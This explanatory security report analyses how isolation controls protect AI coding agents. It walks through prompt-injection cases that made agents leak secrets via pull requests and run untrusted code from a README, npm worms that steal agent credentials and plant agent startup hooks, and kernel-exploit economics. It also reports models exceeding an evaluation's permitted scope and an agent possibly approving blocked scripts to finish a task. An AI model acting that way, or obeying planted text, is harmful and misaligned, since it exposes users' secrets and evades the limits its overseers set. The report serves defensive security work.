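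Coding agents are often allowed to use services where strangers can read their posts. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes tests by Elad Meged of Novee Security on the agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run in their own code repositories. These agents work in automated pipelines, where nobody checks each step. In Anthropic's pipeline, text in a pull request led the agent to reveal secrets. Anthropic fixed each flaw Meged reported, but in the last round he still recovered secrets without any connection to a server of his own.

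Meged blames a combination of separate decisions. The agent program approves a command because it looks harmless, then publishes the output by default. A developer's local agent usually has more supervision, but it can leak data in a similar way if it can post comments on GitHub. Blocking GitHub would often make the agent useless for the task. It helps more to keep secrets out of the agent's reach and let it post only where the task requires, or only after the developer has read the text.

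Google's Gemini CLI had a different fault in the same tests. It did not enforce a restriction the operator had configured, and Google rated the flaw 10.0, the maximum severity score, in its advisory. A hypervisor cannot enforce an agent's own rules about which commands to accept, because its boundary is around the whole machine.

### Code that ran before the user gave consent

Some attacks on coding agents work without persuading the model to do anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code that let code from a project run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository to review someone's changes and opened it in Claude Code. The repository's settings defined a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a certain point. Claude Code read the settings at startup and ran the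 hook before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

The model was not involved, so its resistance to injection was irrelevant. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before it reads or runs a project's configuration. The company advises other developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet.

A virtual machine or an OS sandbox around the whole agent would have contained the hook, but Claude Code's built-in sandbox would not have, because hooks run outside it. NVIDIA recommends that developers sandbox the editor and everything it starts, including hooks.

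The fix also leaves a decision to the user. Someone who routinely accepts the trust prompt will still run whatever the project's settings contain.

### Which control stops which outcome

The table sorts the results of a successful injection by the control that prevents each one. Its entries apply if the sandbox covers the whole agent and if an OS sandbox and a virtual machine have the same policy.

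| What the attacker achieves | What stops it |
| :- | :- |
| Reading SSH keys or cloud credentials outside the project | File policy |
| Changing a startup file so that code runs later without a sandbox | File policy |
| Changing the agent's own hooks or standing instructions | File policy that protects those files inside the workspace |
| Sending project secrets to an unapproved server | Egress control |
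| Opening a remote connection through which the attacker controls the machine | Egress control |
| Taking over the host through a flaw in its kernel | Hypervisor only, if the flaw is unpatched |
| Uploading workspace files through an approved service | None of these |
| Posting a secret where the agent has permission to write | None of these |
| Adding harmful code to the project, which the developer later runs elsewhere | None of these |

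Most of these outcomes do not depend on the kernel. NVIDIA's security team ranks controls similarly, based on its own experience. Its mandatory controls are limits on network connections, a block on writes outside the workspace, and a block on changes to configuration files. It recommends virtualization, among other controls, to reduce the remaining risk.

The last three rows need other measures. Developers can give an agent credentials for a single task, keep secrets out of the workspace, and review changes before running them outside the sandbox. Using a fresh environment for each task also removes planted text left by an earlier session, unless that text is also in the shared project folder. These measures work with either kind of boundary.

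### When the agent downloads and runs a program

Besides misusing the agent's ordinary commands, an injection can cause the agent to download and run a program. The blog post *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) reports that a README could lead Claude Code with Anthropic's Fable 5 model to run untrusted code without asking. In ten runs, however, the model refused twice and safety classifiers triggered four times.

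Once the program starts, the attacker no longer needs the model to obey further instructions and is in much the same position as the author of a malicious package. The program can search every readable file in seconds and adapt to the machine on its own. A classifier that reviews the agent's commands may have checked only a request to run a setup script. If the model detects the attack a moment later, the program may already have finished.

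The OS sandbox still applies to the program. Under a strict policy, the program can damage the workspace and misuse approved services, but it must break the sandbox to reach anything else. It could do so by attacking the host kernel directly, which is why NVIDIA recommends a separate kernel for agents that run arbitrary code.

The third of the five conditions, a working kernel exploit, is more plausible for an injection than for a mistaken command, because an attacker can prepare the exploit in advance and needs the agent only to start it. Most injections don't need a kernel exploit, since ordinary commands can often reach the developer's credentials and source code.

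Egress control can prevent the download if the program comes from an unapproved server. It helps less when the attacker hosts the program on a code-sharing site or package registry that the developer has approved. It does not help when the program is already in the repository, because the agent doesn't need to download it. A developer who asks an agent to build and test a stranger's project is asking it to run the stranger's code, even if the text contains no planted instructions.

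## Malicious packages that run the attacker's own code

When a coding agent installs a package, it often runs code from that package in the same step. An attacker who controls the package can write that code in advance and test it on ordinary machines until it works. Unlike an injected instruction, an install script runs without passing through the model, so the model's resistance to manipulation makes no difference once installation begins.

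### How an installation runs code

npm, the main source of JavaScript packages, is both a public registry and the program that installs packages from it. Each package includes a file called `package.json`, which can list commands for npm to run before, during or after installation. Most publishers use these install scripts for ordinary jobs, such as compiling code for the user's processor. Until July 2026, npm ran them by default.

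When an agent runs `npm install` with the name of a package, npm downloads that package and its dependencies. If any of them lists a `preinstall` command, npm runs it under the developer's account. The permission prompt shows only the `npm install` command. The model sees the output after the script has started, and the attacker can make that output look normal.

The model can still refuse to install a package that looks suspicious, but a malicious package may show no warning signs. In August 2026, a worm (a program that spreads by itself) called ChainDrop infected some of the most widely used packages on npm. According to *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, the attacker took over a maintainer's GitHub account and used the projects' own release process to publish the malware. The packages had their real names, long histories and valid provenance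 attestations, which are signed records of a release's source and build process, so a careful human reviewer would probably have accepted them too.

### How agents change the exposure

All the attacks described here would also work against a person typing the install command. Agents mainly increase the number of installations and reduce the attention each one gets. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloom Security that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. Usually nobody reviews the package or its maintainer. The estimate uses data from dozens of organizations, but it doesn't include how many packages developers install themselves, so it doesn't show how much agents have added.

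Agents can also install malicious code through their own errors. A model sometimes writes the name of a package that does not exist, and the installation fails. But if an attacker notices that models tend to invent a particular name and registers it, the next agent to make the same mistake will install the attacker's code. The attackers in the campaigns below did not need this trick because they took over existing packages.

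New projects are also exposed. An established project usually has a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package so that later installations fetch the same ones. An agent that starts a new project has no lockfile and typically gets the newest versions. ChainDrop reached Backstage, a widely used open-source tool, because Backstage's automated tests create a new application and install its packages fresh, so the main repository's lockfile did not apply.

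StepSecurity searched about 44,000 of the public build jobs it monitors, all from an eight-hour window, for connections to ChainDrop's server. Excluding its own experiments, it found ten jobs that had connected, all at Backstage. That is about one job in 4,400 during one of the largest outbreaks so far. The figure is only a rough guide to a developer's risk, because many of those jobs probably installed nothing from npm and build servers differ from developers' laptops.

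Outbreaks have become more common. Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* counts 14 campaigns against package registries and developer tools in 2025 and 37 between January and 7 June 2026, although the company had less visibility into the earlier attacks.

### Shai-Hulud and its April successor

Shai-Hulud is a family of npm worms that appeared in September 2025. The worms steal a developer's package-publishing tokens, add themselves to the developer's packages and publish new versions, which infect the next people to install them. Phoenix Security reports that, in a larger wave that November, Datadog tracked 1,092 malicious versions of at least 796 packages, and Wiz tracked more than 25,000 repositories of stolen data across about 350 GitHub users.

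On 29 April 2026, attackers published malicious versions of four packages for SAP's business software. According to Snyk (2026), a security company, an install script downloaded Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript, and used it to run a credential stealer. The malware then created repositories on the victims' GitHub accounts to hold the stolen data. Phoenix Security counted about 1,800 of these repositories. It also says this was the first campaign to plant a startup hook for Claude Code, which would run the malware again whenever the developer opened a session in the project.

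To see what isolation would have changed, assume an OS sandbox that covers the agent and every program it starts. It hides the credentials in the home directory, allows writes only to the workspace, and permits connections only to npm and GitHub. The alternative is a microVM with the same workspace and allowed connections, and with none of the developer's credentials copied into it.

In the OS sandbox, the April malware would have started normally and could have downloaded Bun, because Bun comes from GitHub. But without the developer's GitHub token it could not have created a repository on the developer's account, and without an npm token it could not have published infected packages. It would have got just as far in the microVM. In either, it could have read any secrets in the workspace and used a GitHub token stored there to send them out.

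### IronWorm

IronWorm was a smaller campaign with more elaborate malware. JFrog's original analysis, *IronWorm* (2026), traces it to packages from one compromised npm account, each containing a Linux program that ran at installation. SC Media's *IronWorm malware, similar to Shai-Hulud, hits 57 projects across 9 organizations* reports that JFrog counted 37 malicious package versions. JFrog also found 57 malicious commits across nine GitHub organizations, backdated to look years old. Some used the author name "claude", so a developer might take them for an AI assistant's work.

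The malware checked 86 environment variables, settings a program passes to the programs it starts. Fourteen of them hold keys for AI services such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It also searched more than twenty locations for credential files, including the login files of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. A separate part of the malware altered Exodus, a cryptocurrency wallet, to capture its password and recovery phrase.

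The OS sandbox would have hidden the credential files and prevented changes to the wallet program. IronWorm sent its data through Tor, a network that conceals where traffic goes, and it had to download the Tor software first. Neither the download site nor the Tor network would have been on the approved list.

However, a rule about files does not hide environment variables. If a developer starts an agent from a shell that holds an API key, the install script can inherit that key. A microVM starts with its own environment, so the key is absent unless someone passes it in. The developer can get the same result in an OS sandbox by removing secrets from the environment before starting the agent.

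The agent's own login is harder to hide from a malicious package. When the whole agent runs inside a boundary, it normally needs its login there too, and the package may be able to read the file that stores it. A microVM does not solve this problem. One solution for either boundary is to keep the login outside and have a proxy add it to the agent's requests.

### ChainDrop

ChainDrop's payload closely resembles Shai-Hulud's. Likhith counts 444 infected packages and 2,212 malicious versions in under four hours on 4 August 2026. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore counts fewer versions, over 1,300, but puts their combined downloads at 2 billion a month. That figure greatly overstates the number of infections, because it covers a whole month and npm began removing the malicious versions about an hour after the first appeared. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, detected the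 worm running in ten environments.

The worm took npm and GitHub tokens, SSH keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. It also looked for the credentials of AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. It wrote startup hooks for Claude Code and VS Code so that it would run again later. The VS Code hook worked, but Unit 42 found that the Claude Code hook was faulty in the version it examined, because the script looked for the main program in the wrong folder.

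| What ChainDrop tries to do | In the OS sandbox | In the microVM |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Read credentials in the home directory | The kernel refuses | The guest has no copy of them |
| Read secrets in the workspace | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Send data to the attacker's server | The proxy refuses | The proxy refuses |
| Upload data to GitHub | Succeeds if the worm has a token and can reach GitHub's API | Same |
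| Add startup hooks to the workspace | Succeeds unless the policy protects those files | Same |
| Keep running after the installation ends | Possible, under the same restrictions | Possible until the guest stops |

The fifth row matters because the host's editor may later run those hooks outside either boundary.

A list of approved destinations would block ChainDrop from reaching the attacker's server. Likhith claims that the list stops the worm earlier, at the first step, because the worm cannot download Bun. But Bun comes from GitHub, which many developers will have approved, and the worm skips the download if Bun is already installed.

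Hiding the developer's GitHub token may not fully stop malware from uploading data through GitHub. Unit 42 found that ChainDrop can publish a stolen token in a public commit message, and that other copies of the worm search GitHub for these messages. A copy with no token of its own could therefore use another victim's token to upload data from the workspace. The Claude Cowork leak similarly used an access key that the attacker supplied. GitHub's API has a separate address from the one that serves repositories, so developers can reduce the risk by leaving the API off the list when the task doesn't need it.

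Credentials can also sit outside files. Unit 42 observed ChainDrop running `gh auth token`, which makes GitHub's command-line tool print the user's token. The tool can keep that token in the operating system's credential store, so an OS sandbox has to block access to the store as well as to files. A guest VM has no access to the host's store by default.

The two analyses disagree about one destructive feature. Likhith reports that ChainDrop installs a monitor that runs the attacker's code if the victim revokes the stolen GitHub token. Unit 42 found the installer for this monitor but no code that starts it. Either way, the monitor's files would go in the home directory, where the OS sandbox would block the write. In the microVM, they would go in the guest's home directory.

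Neither boundary protects against a package installed outside it. On 8 October 2026, researchers found a malicious release of the developer kit for Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in isolated environments. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that developers install the kit directly on their own machines, so the malware ran outside Tensorlake's isolation. The malware could also, in some circumstances, wipe the victim's home directory if the victim revoked a stolen token. A developer who confines the agent but installs its packages in an ordinary terminal takes the same risk.

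### New defaults in package managers

npm no longer runs dependencies' install scripts by default. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), which announced npm version 12 in July, says that a project must now approve the scripts it wants. npm also stopped fetching packages from Git repositories or other web addresses unless the user allows it. The second change closes a gap in the older option for turning scripts off. With that option on, a package from a Git repository could still run code during installation, according to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026).

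Some packages run code without listing a script, because npm automatically compiles any package that contains a certain build file. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) says the new default blocks these builds too. Attackers continued to use them. IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* describes an October 2026 worm that started through such a build and also used hooks in AI coding assistants. JFrog linked 25 package names to the campaign and found 42 compromised repositories.

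ChainDrop and the Tensorlake malware both used `preinstall` scripts after npm 12 had turned them off. Presumably many machines still had an older npm or used a different package manager. A developer who wants this protection should check which npm version the agent runs, including inside a container or virtual machine image.

npm still runs approved scripts, and it stores the approvals in `package.json`, a project file that the agent can normally edit. If an installation fails because npm blocked a script, an agent trying to finish its task might approve the script and try again. A permission rule that reserves these approvals for the developer would prevent this.

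Malicious code can also run when someone uses the package, not just during installation. GitHub says attackers favor install scripts because the scripts spread malware faster. But an agent often runs the project's tests within minutes of installing a package, and those tests load the package's code, so an attacker who moved the malware out of the install script would lose little time. The new npm defaults also don't apply to other languages, and IronWorm could add itself to Python and Rust packages as well.

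A waiting period gives others time to discover the malware. Robert, a technical blogger, reports that pnpm, an alternative to npm, has blocked install scripts since January 2025 and has refused packages less than 24 hours old since April 2026. npm offers a similar delay but leaves it off by default. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes package updates, now waits three days, except for security fixes.

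Waiting 24 hours before installing new releases would have prevented most of these infections. Researchers caught the Tensorlake release about 11 minutes after publication, and npm reverted the 11 packages at the center of the ChainDrop outbreak within nine hours. StepSecurity's automated system flagged ChainDrop's releases within minutes, so discovery doesn't depend on someone else getting infected first. A delay doesn't stop malware that goes unnoticed for longer, and it can hold back urgent fixes if the package manager makes no exception for them. For most developers, it is still an easy way to reduce the chance that a malicious package reaches the machine.

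### IronWorm's rootkit

IronWorm contained a rootkit, a program that hides an attacker's presence on a machine. The rootkit used eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel and is used by many monitoring tools. It removed IronWorm's processes and network connections from the lists Linux shows users, and it killed programs that tried to trace the malware.

IronWorm's rootkit ran in the kernel by using a power that Linux deliberately gives to root, the administrator account. A kernel exploit gains a power that Linux forbids, so the rootkit isn't evidence that malicious packages already carry kernel exploits. JFrog says that all the rootkit's features work on a standard server where the malware runs as root, and describes no step that would make an ordinary user root. OSV's *MAL-2026-4691* (2026), a database entry for one of the packages, says that the program runs with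 the privileges of whoever installs it. Phoenix Security found no traditional software vulnerability in the attack.

ChainDrop also used root access on GitHub's build machines, where `sudo`, the standard command for acting as root, needs no password. It ran a helper through `sudo` to read secrets from another program's memory. On a developer's laptop, `sudo` usually requires a password.

On a laptop where npm runs under an ordinary account, IronWorm could therefore have stolen the developer's credentials, but its rootkit would normally have failed to load. In an OS sandbox, the rootkit would also normally have failed to load, and IronWorm could not have reached the credentials.

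In a microVM, the rootkit might have worked, because agents often have root there. It would have affected only what the guest's own tools display, so a developer searching inside the guest might have found nothing, but a proxy on the host would still have recorded the malware's attempts to connect. Deleting the guest would have removed the rootkit. JFrog notes that kernel lockdown, a Linux setting that restricts even root, disables the rootkit's most effective ways of hiding.

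A container that runs with full root powers on Linux is more dangerous, because IronWorm's rootkit could load into the host's kernel and hide the malware from the developer's own tools. Containers don't grant these powers by default, but some developers turn them on so that an agent can test system software or run Docker. A virtual machine is a much better choice for that work, even if kernel exploits are not a concern. An agent that can work from an ordinary account does not need these powers. To take over the host from a well-configured OS sandbox, IronWorm would have needed an exploit as well as its rootkit, and JFrog's analysis does not mention one.

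## Whether these attackers would add a kernel exploit

IronWorm apparently carried no kernel exploit. Whether other attackers would go further is the third of the five conditions.

In April 2026, Multikernel Technologies, the company behind Sandlock, argued that they would not. The argument has three premises:

1. A coding agent is not an adversary. It makes mistakes, but it does not try to break out.
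2. Prompt injection does its harm through ordinary commands.
3. Attackers who use injection do not chain kernel exploits onto it.

Multikernel concluded that the sandbox policy matters most and that a hypervisor adds little. The company benefits if developers agree, because it builds an OS sandbox, while Docker has the opposite interest.

The three premises leave out malicious packages, whose authors are plainly adversaries, although Multikernel's own threat model includes such packages. In the Sandlock paper, published a month later, Wang and Zheng assume that package scripts and other attacker-influenced code may run inside the sandbox, but they trust the host kernel. Trusting the kernel is a reasonable way to limit the paper's scope, but it leaves open whether the attacker's code would target the kernel.

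### Agents as adversaries

The first premise fits the accidents described earlier, in which no agent attacked the kernel, even when the kernel refused it access. But agents do not behave this way in every setting. OpenAI says that its own models drove the July 2026 compromise of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while it was evaluating them. OpenAI also reports that models from two laboratories exceeded the permitted scope of a UK AI Security Institute test that began the same month.

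Both incidents show that an agent can act like an adversary without anyone having hijacked it. But they happened in cyber evaluations, where the model's task is to find and exploit weaknesses, so they don't show how often an agent would attack a sandbox during ordinary work such as fixing a bug.

An agent can also run a kernel exploit because someone gave it one. Copy Fail, a Linux flaw made public in late April 2026, lets an ordinary user gain full control of a machine. Within days, someone had published a skill (a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular job) that equips an agent to exploit it. The security company Socket audited the skill on 30 April, and its *cve-2026-31431-copy-fail* (2026) rates the skill high-risk but "not confirmed malware", because it does what it claims to do. A professional tester might want such a tool, but once it is installed, a planted instruction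 could cause the agent to use it.

### Injection through ordinary commands

The second premise describes the known injections well. The phishing prompt at Anthropic made the agent read a file and send it to a server, and the Claude Cowork leak used a permitted upload. But an ordinary command can also start the attacker's own program. And ordinary commands are enough for an attacker only while they can reach something worth stealing, which a strict sandbox policy is meant to prevent.

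In July 2025, a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) combined prompt injection with conventional software flaws while testing ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a remote computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two flaws that it first thought attackers could not exploit because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with agent hijacking, and the full attack succeeded about half the time. A sophisticated attacker could have used it to control the systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

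OpenAI does not describe either flaw used in the test as a kernel flaw. The test still shows that an attacker who hijacks an agent can exploit a conventional flaw that seemed harmless alone. It is weaker evidence of what criminals do, because the testers were government experts with early access to the product.

### The attacker's costs and returns

The third premise is about incentives. Suppose a campaign reaches N machines, and its author is considering a kernel exploit. The exploit helps only on the share of machines, s, where a sandbox blocks the theft and leaves no easier way around it. Of those machines, a share m run a kernel that the exploit works on, and it succeeds there with probability r. If a successful theft is worth V, adding the exploit pays when

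N × s × m × r × V > K

K is the cost of the exploit plus anything the attacker loses because the exploit reveals the campaign sooner.

Suppose an attacker targets 10,000 machines, each worth $50 to them, with an exploit that works on 30% of the kernels and succeeds 90% of the time on those. If sandboxes would otherwise block the theft on 2% of the machines, the exploit earns the attacker $2,700. If they would block it on half, it earns $67,500. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the hacking contest Pwn2Own has historically paid $20,000 for a Linux kernel privilege escalation, while an automated search by OpenAI recently produced them for about $1,279 each. At the contest price, the exploit is profitable only in the second case. At OpenAI's cost, or with a free public exploit, it could be profitable in both.

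Full control of the computer can still help an attacker who can already read the developer's credentials, for example by hiding malware and making it harder to remove. In March 2026, Hackaday pointed out that kernel flaws could help package malware this way even on single-user computers.

Satou (2026), in *IronWorm Returns as jscrambler, Rustier Than Ever*, reports that on Linux the second version of IronWorm first tries to install itself as a system-wide service, which normally requires root. If that fails, it installs a service under the user's own account or a scheduled job instead. Satou describes no exploit for gaining root. The analysis appeared on 12 July, more than two months after exploits for Copy Fail became public, so the attackers could have added one without finding a flaw themselves. They may have thought that most targets had installed the fix, or that they already had what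 they wanted. Either way, this is good evidence for Multikernel's third premise, at least for machines without a sandbox.

Other malware does not even try for root. CanisterWorm, an npm worm that Aikido analyzed, installs itself as a service under the user's account.

Attackers can also gain privileges by asking the user for them. Xygeni's *Permission Slip* describes npm packages that request elevated rights on Windows and then run as SYSTEM, an account with nearly complete control of the machine. On macOS, a package listed in OffSeq's *@copilot-mcp/apex (npm) · Malicious Code* displays a dialog that asks for the administrator's password. These requests take attackers almost no effort and work on fully updated machines if the user agrees.

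An OS sandbox can make a request for the developer's `sudo` password useless. On Linux, programs confined with bubblewrap or Landlock normally run under a setting that prevents `sudo` from giving them root, even if the developer types the password. A kernel exploit is then more useful to the attacker because an easier method no longer works.

The attacker may have other easy options, though, such as an approved upload route or a command excluded from the sandbox. These options don't depend on the victim's kernel, so most attackers would probably look for them first. A kernel exploit becomes more attractive as developers close these gaps.

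### Crashes, detection and kernel versions

Kernel exploits were a poor choice for malware that runs on thousands of unknown machines, because an exploit for one kernel version may not work on the next. A failed exploit can crash the machine, which may lead the victim to investigate. It can also trigger security software that would have missed an ordinary file read.

Public exploits for Linux became more reliable in 2026. *Dirty Frag*, made public in May, is a pair of flaws that together give an ordinary user root. Hyunwoo Kim, who found it, said that a failed attempt does not crash the kernel and that the success rate is "very high" (The Hacker News, *Linux Kernel Dirty Frag LPE Exploit Enables Root Access Across Major Distributions*, 2026). Kim combined the flaws because each works on some systems where the other does not. They affect recent versions of Ubuntu, Fedora, Red Hat Enterprise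 Linux and openSUSE, among other systems.

Another exploit became public in the autumn, before any fix was available. Linux Magazine's *Working Exploit for a Linux Kernel Flaw Made Public* reports that the company TuxCare used it to gain root on three versions of AlmaLinux, two of Debian and two of Ubuntu. At that point, nobody had reported its use in attacks. To add it to a malicious package, an attacker would have needed to know little about the victim's machine except that it ran Linux.

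The second IronWorm carries separate programs for Linux, macOS and Windows, so the attackers evidently want victims on all three. A Linux kernel exploit would help them with only one.

Updates also reduce the value of a public exploit, because it works only on machines that still have the flaw. A zero-day works on updated machines too, but researchers will probably find it quickly if an attacker puts it in a popular package. They flagged both ChainDrop and the Tensorlake release within minutes, and would soon have found and reported any new exploit inside. Attackers would do better to save a zero-day for a few valuable targets.

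### What investigators have found in packages

The published analyses of ChainDrop and both versions of IronWorm describe no privilege-escalation exploit. Unit 42's wider review of npm attacks also finds that the malware concentrates on stealing publishing tokens and spreading. These findings agree with Multikernel's argument, but three campaigns are a very small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, finding no exploits in three would be statistically consistent with exploits in up to 63% of campaigns. The argument that such exploits are rare depends more on the attacker's incentives than on this count.

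Analysts may also miss an exploit that arrives later. After ChainDrop sends stolen data to its server, it runs any code that the server sends back. Each request identifies the victim's machine, so the operator can send different code to different victims. Unit 42 sent the server dummy data and received an empty reply. The operator may have switched the feature off or reserved it for selected victims.

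In July, Microsoft (2026) found a similar design in malware that attackers had added to npm packages from the AsyncAPI project. Credential theft and other high-risk modules were disabled in the version Microsoft examined, but the attackers could enable them later. Microsoft's account does not indicate that a kernel exploit was among them.

Egress control limits this kind of delivery. ChainDrop accepts code only in replies from the attacker's own server, so blocking that server prevents the second stage even if the malware can still upload data through GitHub. An attacker facing strict egress control would have to include the exploit in the package or deliver it through an approved service.

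Some mass malware does try to escape confinement. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* describes a May 2026 campaign that compromised 317 npm packages, with malware that tries to escape Docker containers through the host's Docker socket. Developers sometimes share this socket, which controls Docker, with a container so that programs inside can start other containers. A program that can use the socket can usually take over the host without a kernel flaw. The attackers evidently thought enough of their victims used containers to justify some extra code. They chose an escape that depends on a common configuration mistake and works across many kernel versions.

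OffSeq's *Malicious code in ppkt2synergy (PyPI)* describes another malicious package, which checks whether it is running in a sandbox. OffSeq does not state what the package does after the check. Malware often checks for sandboxes to hide from researchers, who run suspicious programs in isolated environments, so the check is not evidence that the package tries to escape.

IP-Ninja's *Fake PoC, Real Backdoor* reports malware combined with a kernel exploit, although in a code repository rather than a package. The repository posed as a demonstration of Copy Fail and contained both exploit code and a backdoor. IP-Ninja is a small blog, and independent confirmation would be useful. The exploit was the bait, so the likely victims were people who had chosen to run one, which could have included a developer who asked an agent to test the repository.

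One confirmed package with a working kernel exploit would disprove the claim that these attackers never use them, but it could still be a rare exception, since Phoenix Security counted 37 campaigns in little more than five months. To show that these attackers usually use kernel exploits, investigators would have to examine many campaigns, including the code that servers send after installation, and report how many contained one.

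### Copy Fail in CISA's catalog

Attackers do use kernel exploits elsewhere. On 1 May 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added Copy Fail to its catalog of flaws known to have been exploited. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CISA cited evidence of active exploitation. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* had noted a day earlier that the catalog already contained more than 20 other Linux kernel flaws.

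GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, reproduces the main fields of CISA's entry, including a 15 May deadline for US federal agencies. These fields list the flaw's use in ransomware campaigns as unknown, and they don't identify the attackers or explain how they got onto the machines. The listing confirms that someone used Copy Fail in a real attack, but it doesn't connect the exploit with a malicious package or a coding agent.

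A week later, Microsoft said it had seen "limited in-the-wild activity" that might involve either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*. Microsoft also listed ways attackers could get into a position to use Dirty Frag, including stolen SSH accounts, compromised web applications, service accounts with few privileges, and containers.

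In several of these cases, the account the attacker compromises first gives them very little access. The account that runs a web application, for example, may be able to read only the application's own files, so the attacker has much to gain from root. An unconfined agent on a developer's laptop can already read the developer's credentials, so root adds less. A sandbox makes the laptop more like the web server by leaving less to steal without root.

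Some security companies think the danger already justifies abandoning the shared kernel. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites a warning from Depthfirst, an AI security company, that containers are no longer a security boundary. Depthfirst points to 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026 and to slow fixes from the major distributions. Security companies have a commercial interest in such warnings, but the concern about slow fixes is sound.

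The number of vulnerabilities is less informative, because many kernel flaws do not give an attacker root and others require privileges that a sandboxed program lacks. For example, Cybernews describes a flaw, found by the company XBOW, that an attacker can exploit only with system-wide network administration privileges. An agent in a well-configured OS sandbox doesn't have them. The number also doesn't show which flaws attackers use.

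### How missing sandboxes distort the evidence

If most coding agents run without a sandbox, attackers have little reason to use kernel exploits. The rarity of those exploits would then be weak evidence of what attackers would do against a sandboxed agent.

Suppose only 5% of attacked agents were in a sandbox, and every attacker who met a sandbox used a kernel exploit. A random sample of 20 attacks would still have a 36% chance of including no kernel exploits. A developer who concluded from that sample that sandboxes were safe from kernel attacks would be badly wrong.

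The share of agents that run in sandboxes is uncertain. Codex confines commands by default, while Claude Code requires the user to turn its sandbox on. On Docker's blog, a developer describes letting Claude Code change hundreds of files and install packages under his own account, with "no boundary in sight". He had also stopped reviewing individual changes. One story on a vendor's website is not enough to tell how common this is, but it is an easy way to work.

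Web browsers confine the code from web pages by default, so an attacker who wants control of the computer often needs a second exploit to escape the browser's sandbox. Attackers have combined exploits in this way, most notably to install spyware on the devices of selected people. If confined coding agents become the norm, some attackers will probably add a sandbox escape to their attacks on agents too.

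The evidence from unconfined machines still has some value. The second IronWorm would have benefited from root on an ordinary laptop but apparently carried no exploit, which suggests that a lack of sandboxes to escape wasn't the only reason it had none. An attacker with thousands of other victims can also ignore the few who use a sandbox, until sandbox users are numerous or valuable enough to justify adding an exploit.

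### Mass campaigns and targeted attacks

A mass campaign and an attack on a chosen company have different economics, even if both begin with a malicious package.

| | Mass campaign | Targeted attack |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Meeting a sandbox | Costs the attacker one victim among many | May defeat the whole attack |
| Knowledge of the victim's kernel | Little until the malware runs | The attacker can find out first |
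| Likely kernel exploit, if any | A public exploit for a known flaw | A public exploit or a zero-day |
| Effect of prompt updates | Stops most known exploits | Does not stop a zero-day |

Some attackers already gather information before deciding what to do. In late May 2026, Microsoft (2026) found malicious npm packages whose names imitated companies' internal packages. The attacker hoped that a company's tools would download the public package instead of the private one. The malware collected information about the machine it reached. That information could help an attacker choose an exploit for the victim's kernel, but Microsoft reports only reconnaissance.

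A mass campaign can also become targeted after it begins. ChainDrop's operator could inspect the stolen data, identify a valuable machine, and send that machine different code. An exploit sent this way would risk exposure on only that machine, and researchers analyzing the original package would not find it.

The second IronWorm searches for tools that professional testers use to attack networks, such as Metasploit and Sliver. Satou interprets this as an attempt to target security researchers. Their machines may contain unpublished exploits that the attacker could later use against other people.

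Maintainers of popular packages are also valuable because their access lets an attacker reach other victims, so even a maintainer with no money or secrets of their own can be worth a kernel exploit. The ChainDrop outbreak began with one maintainer's GitHub account. Access to that account was worth a share of everything stolen from the later victims, which could be far more than the $50 assumed above for an ordinary machine. If an exploit costs $20,000 and has a 50% chance of working, it pays against a single maintainer whose access is worth more than $40,000 to the attacker.

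## How AI has changed the cost of kernel exploits

An expert used to need a long time to develop a Linux kernel exploit, and contest prizes of $20,000 or more reflected that. In October 2026, a system of AI agents at OpenAI produced working root exploits for 948 distinct flaws in the Linux kernel, at an average computing cost of $1,279 each.

Cheaper exploits make more targets worth attacking. At OpenAI's average cost, the break-even value for attacking a package maintainer falls from $40,000 in the earlier example to about $2,560. But most attackers don't have OpenAI's tools. OpenAI's agents also attacked from an ordinary user account, which can reach more of the kernel than a sandboxed command can.

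### OpenAI's October run

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes an automated pipeline that finds flaws, writes exploits for them and drafts patches. The target was the latest Linux kernel on a stock desktop system from a widely used distribution, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*. The work went through five stages:

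1. Agents picked out the parts of the kernel that matter for security and that a user with few privileges can reach. This left about 7% of the code.
2. Other agents read that code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. A third group tried to trigger each flaw in an isolated virtual machine and reproduced 1,724 of them.
4. Agents then tried to exploit the most promising flaws, with the distribution's standard protections switched on. They produced 1,169 working root exploits. Some used the same flaw, so OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws.
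5. Agents wrote a patch for each flaw, and human researchers reviewed the exploits and patches before reporting anything to the kernel's maintainers.

Stages 3 and 4 make the results more credible than a list of suspected bugs. A model can easily write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist, but running an exploit shows whether it gives an ordinary user root.

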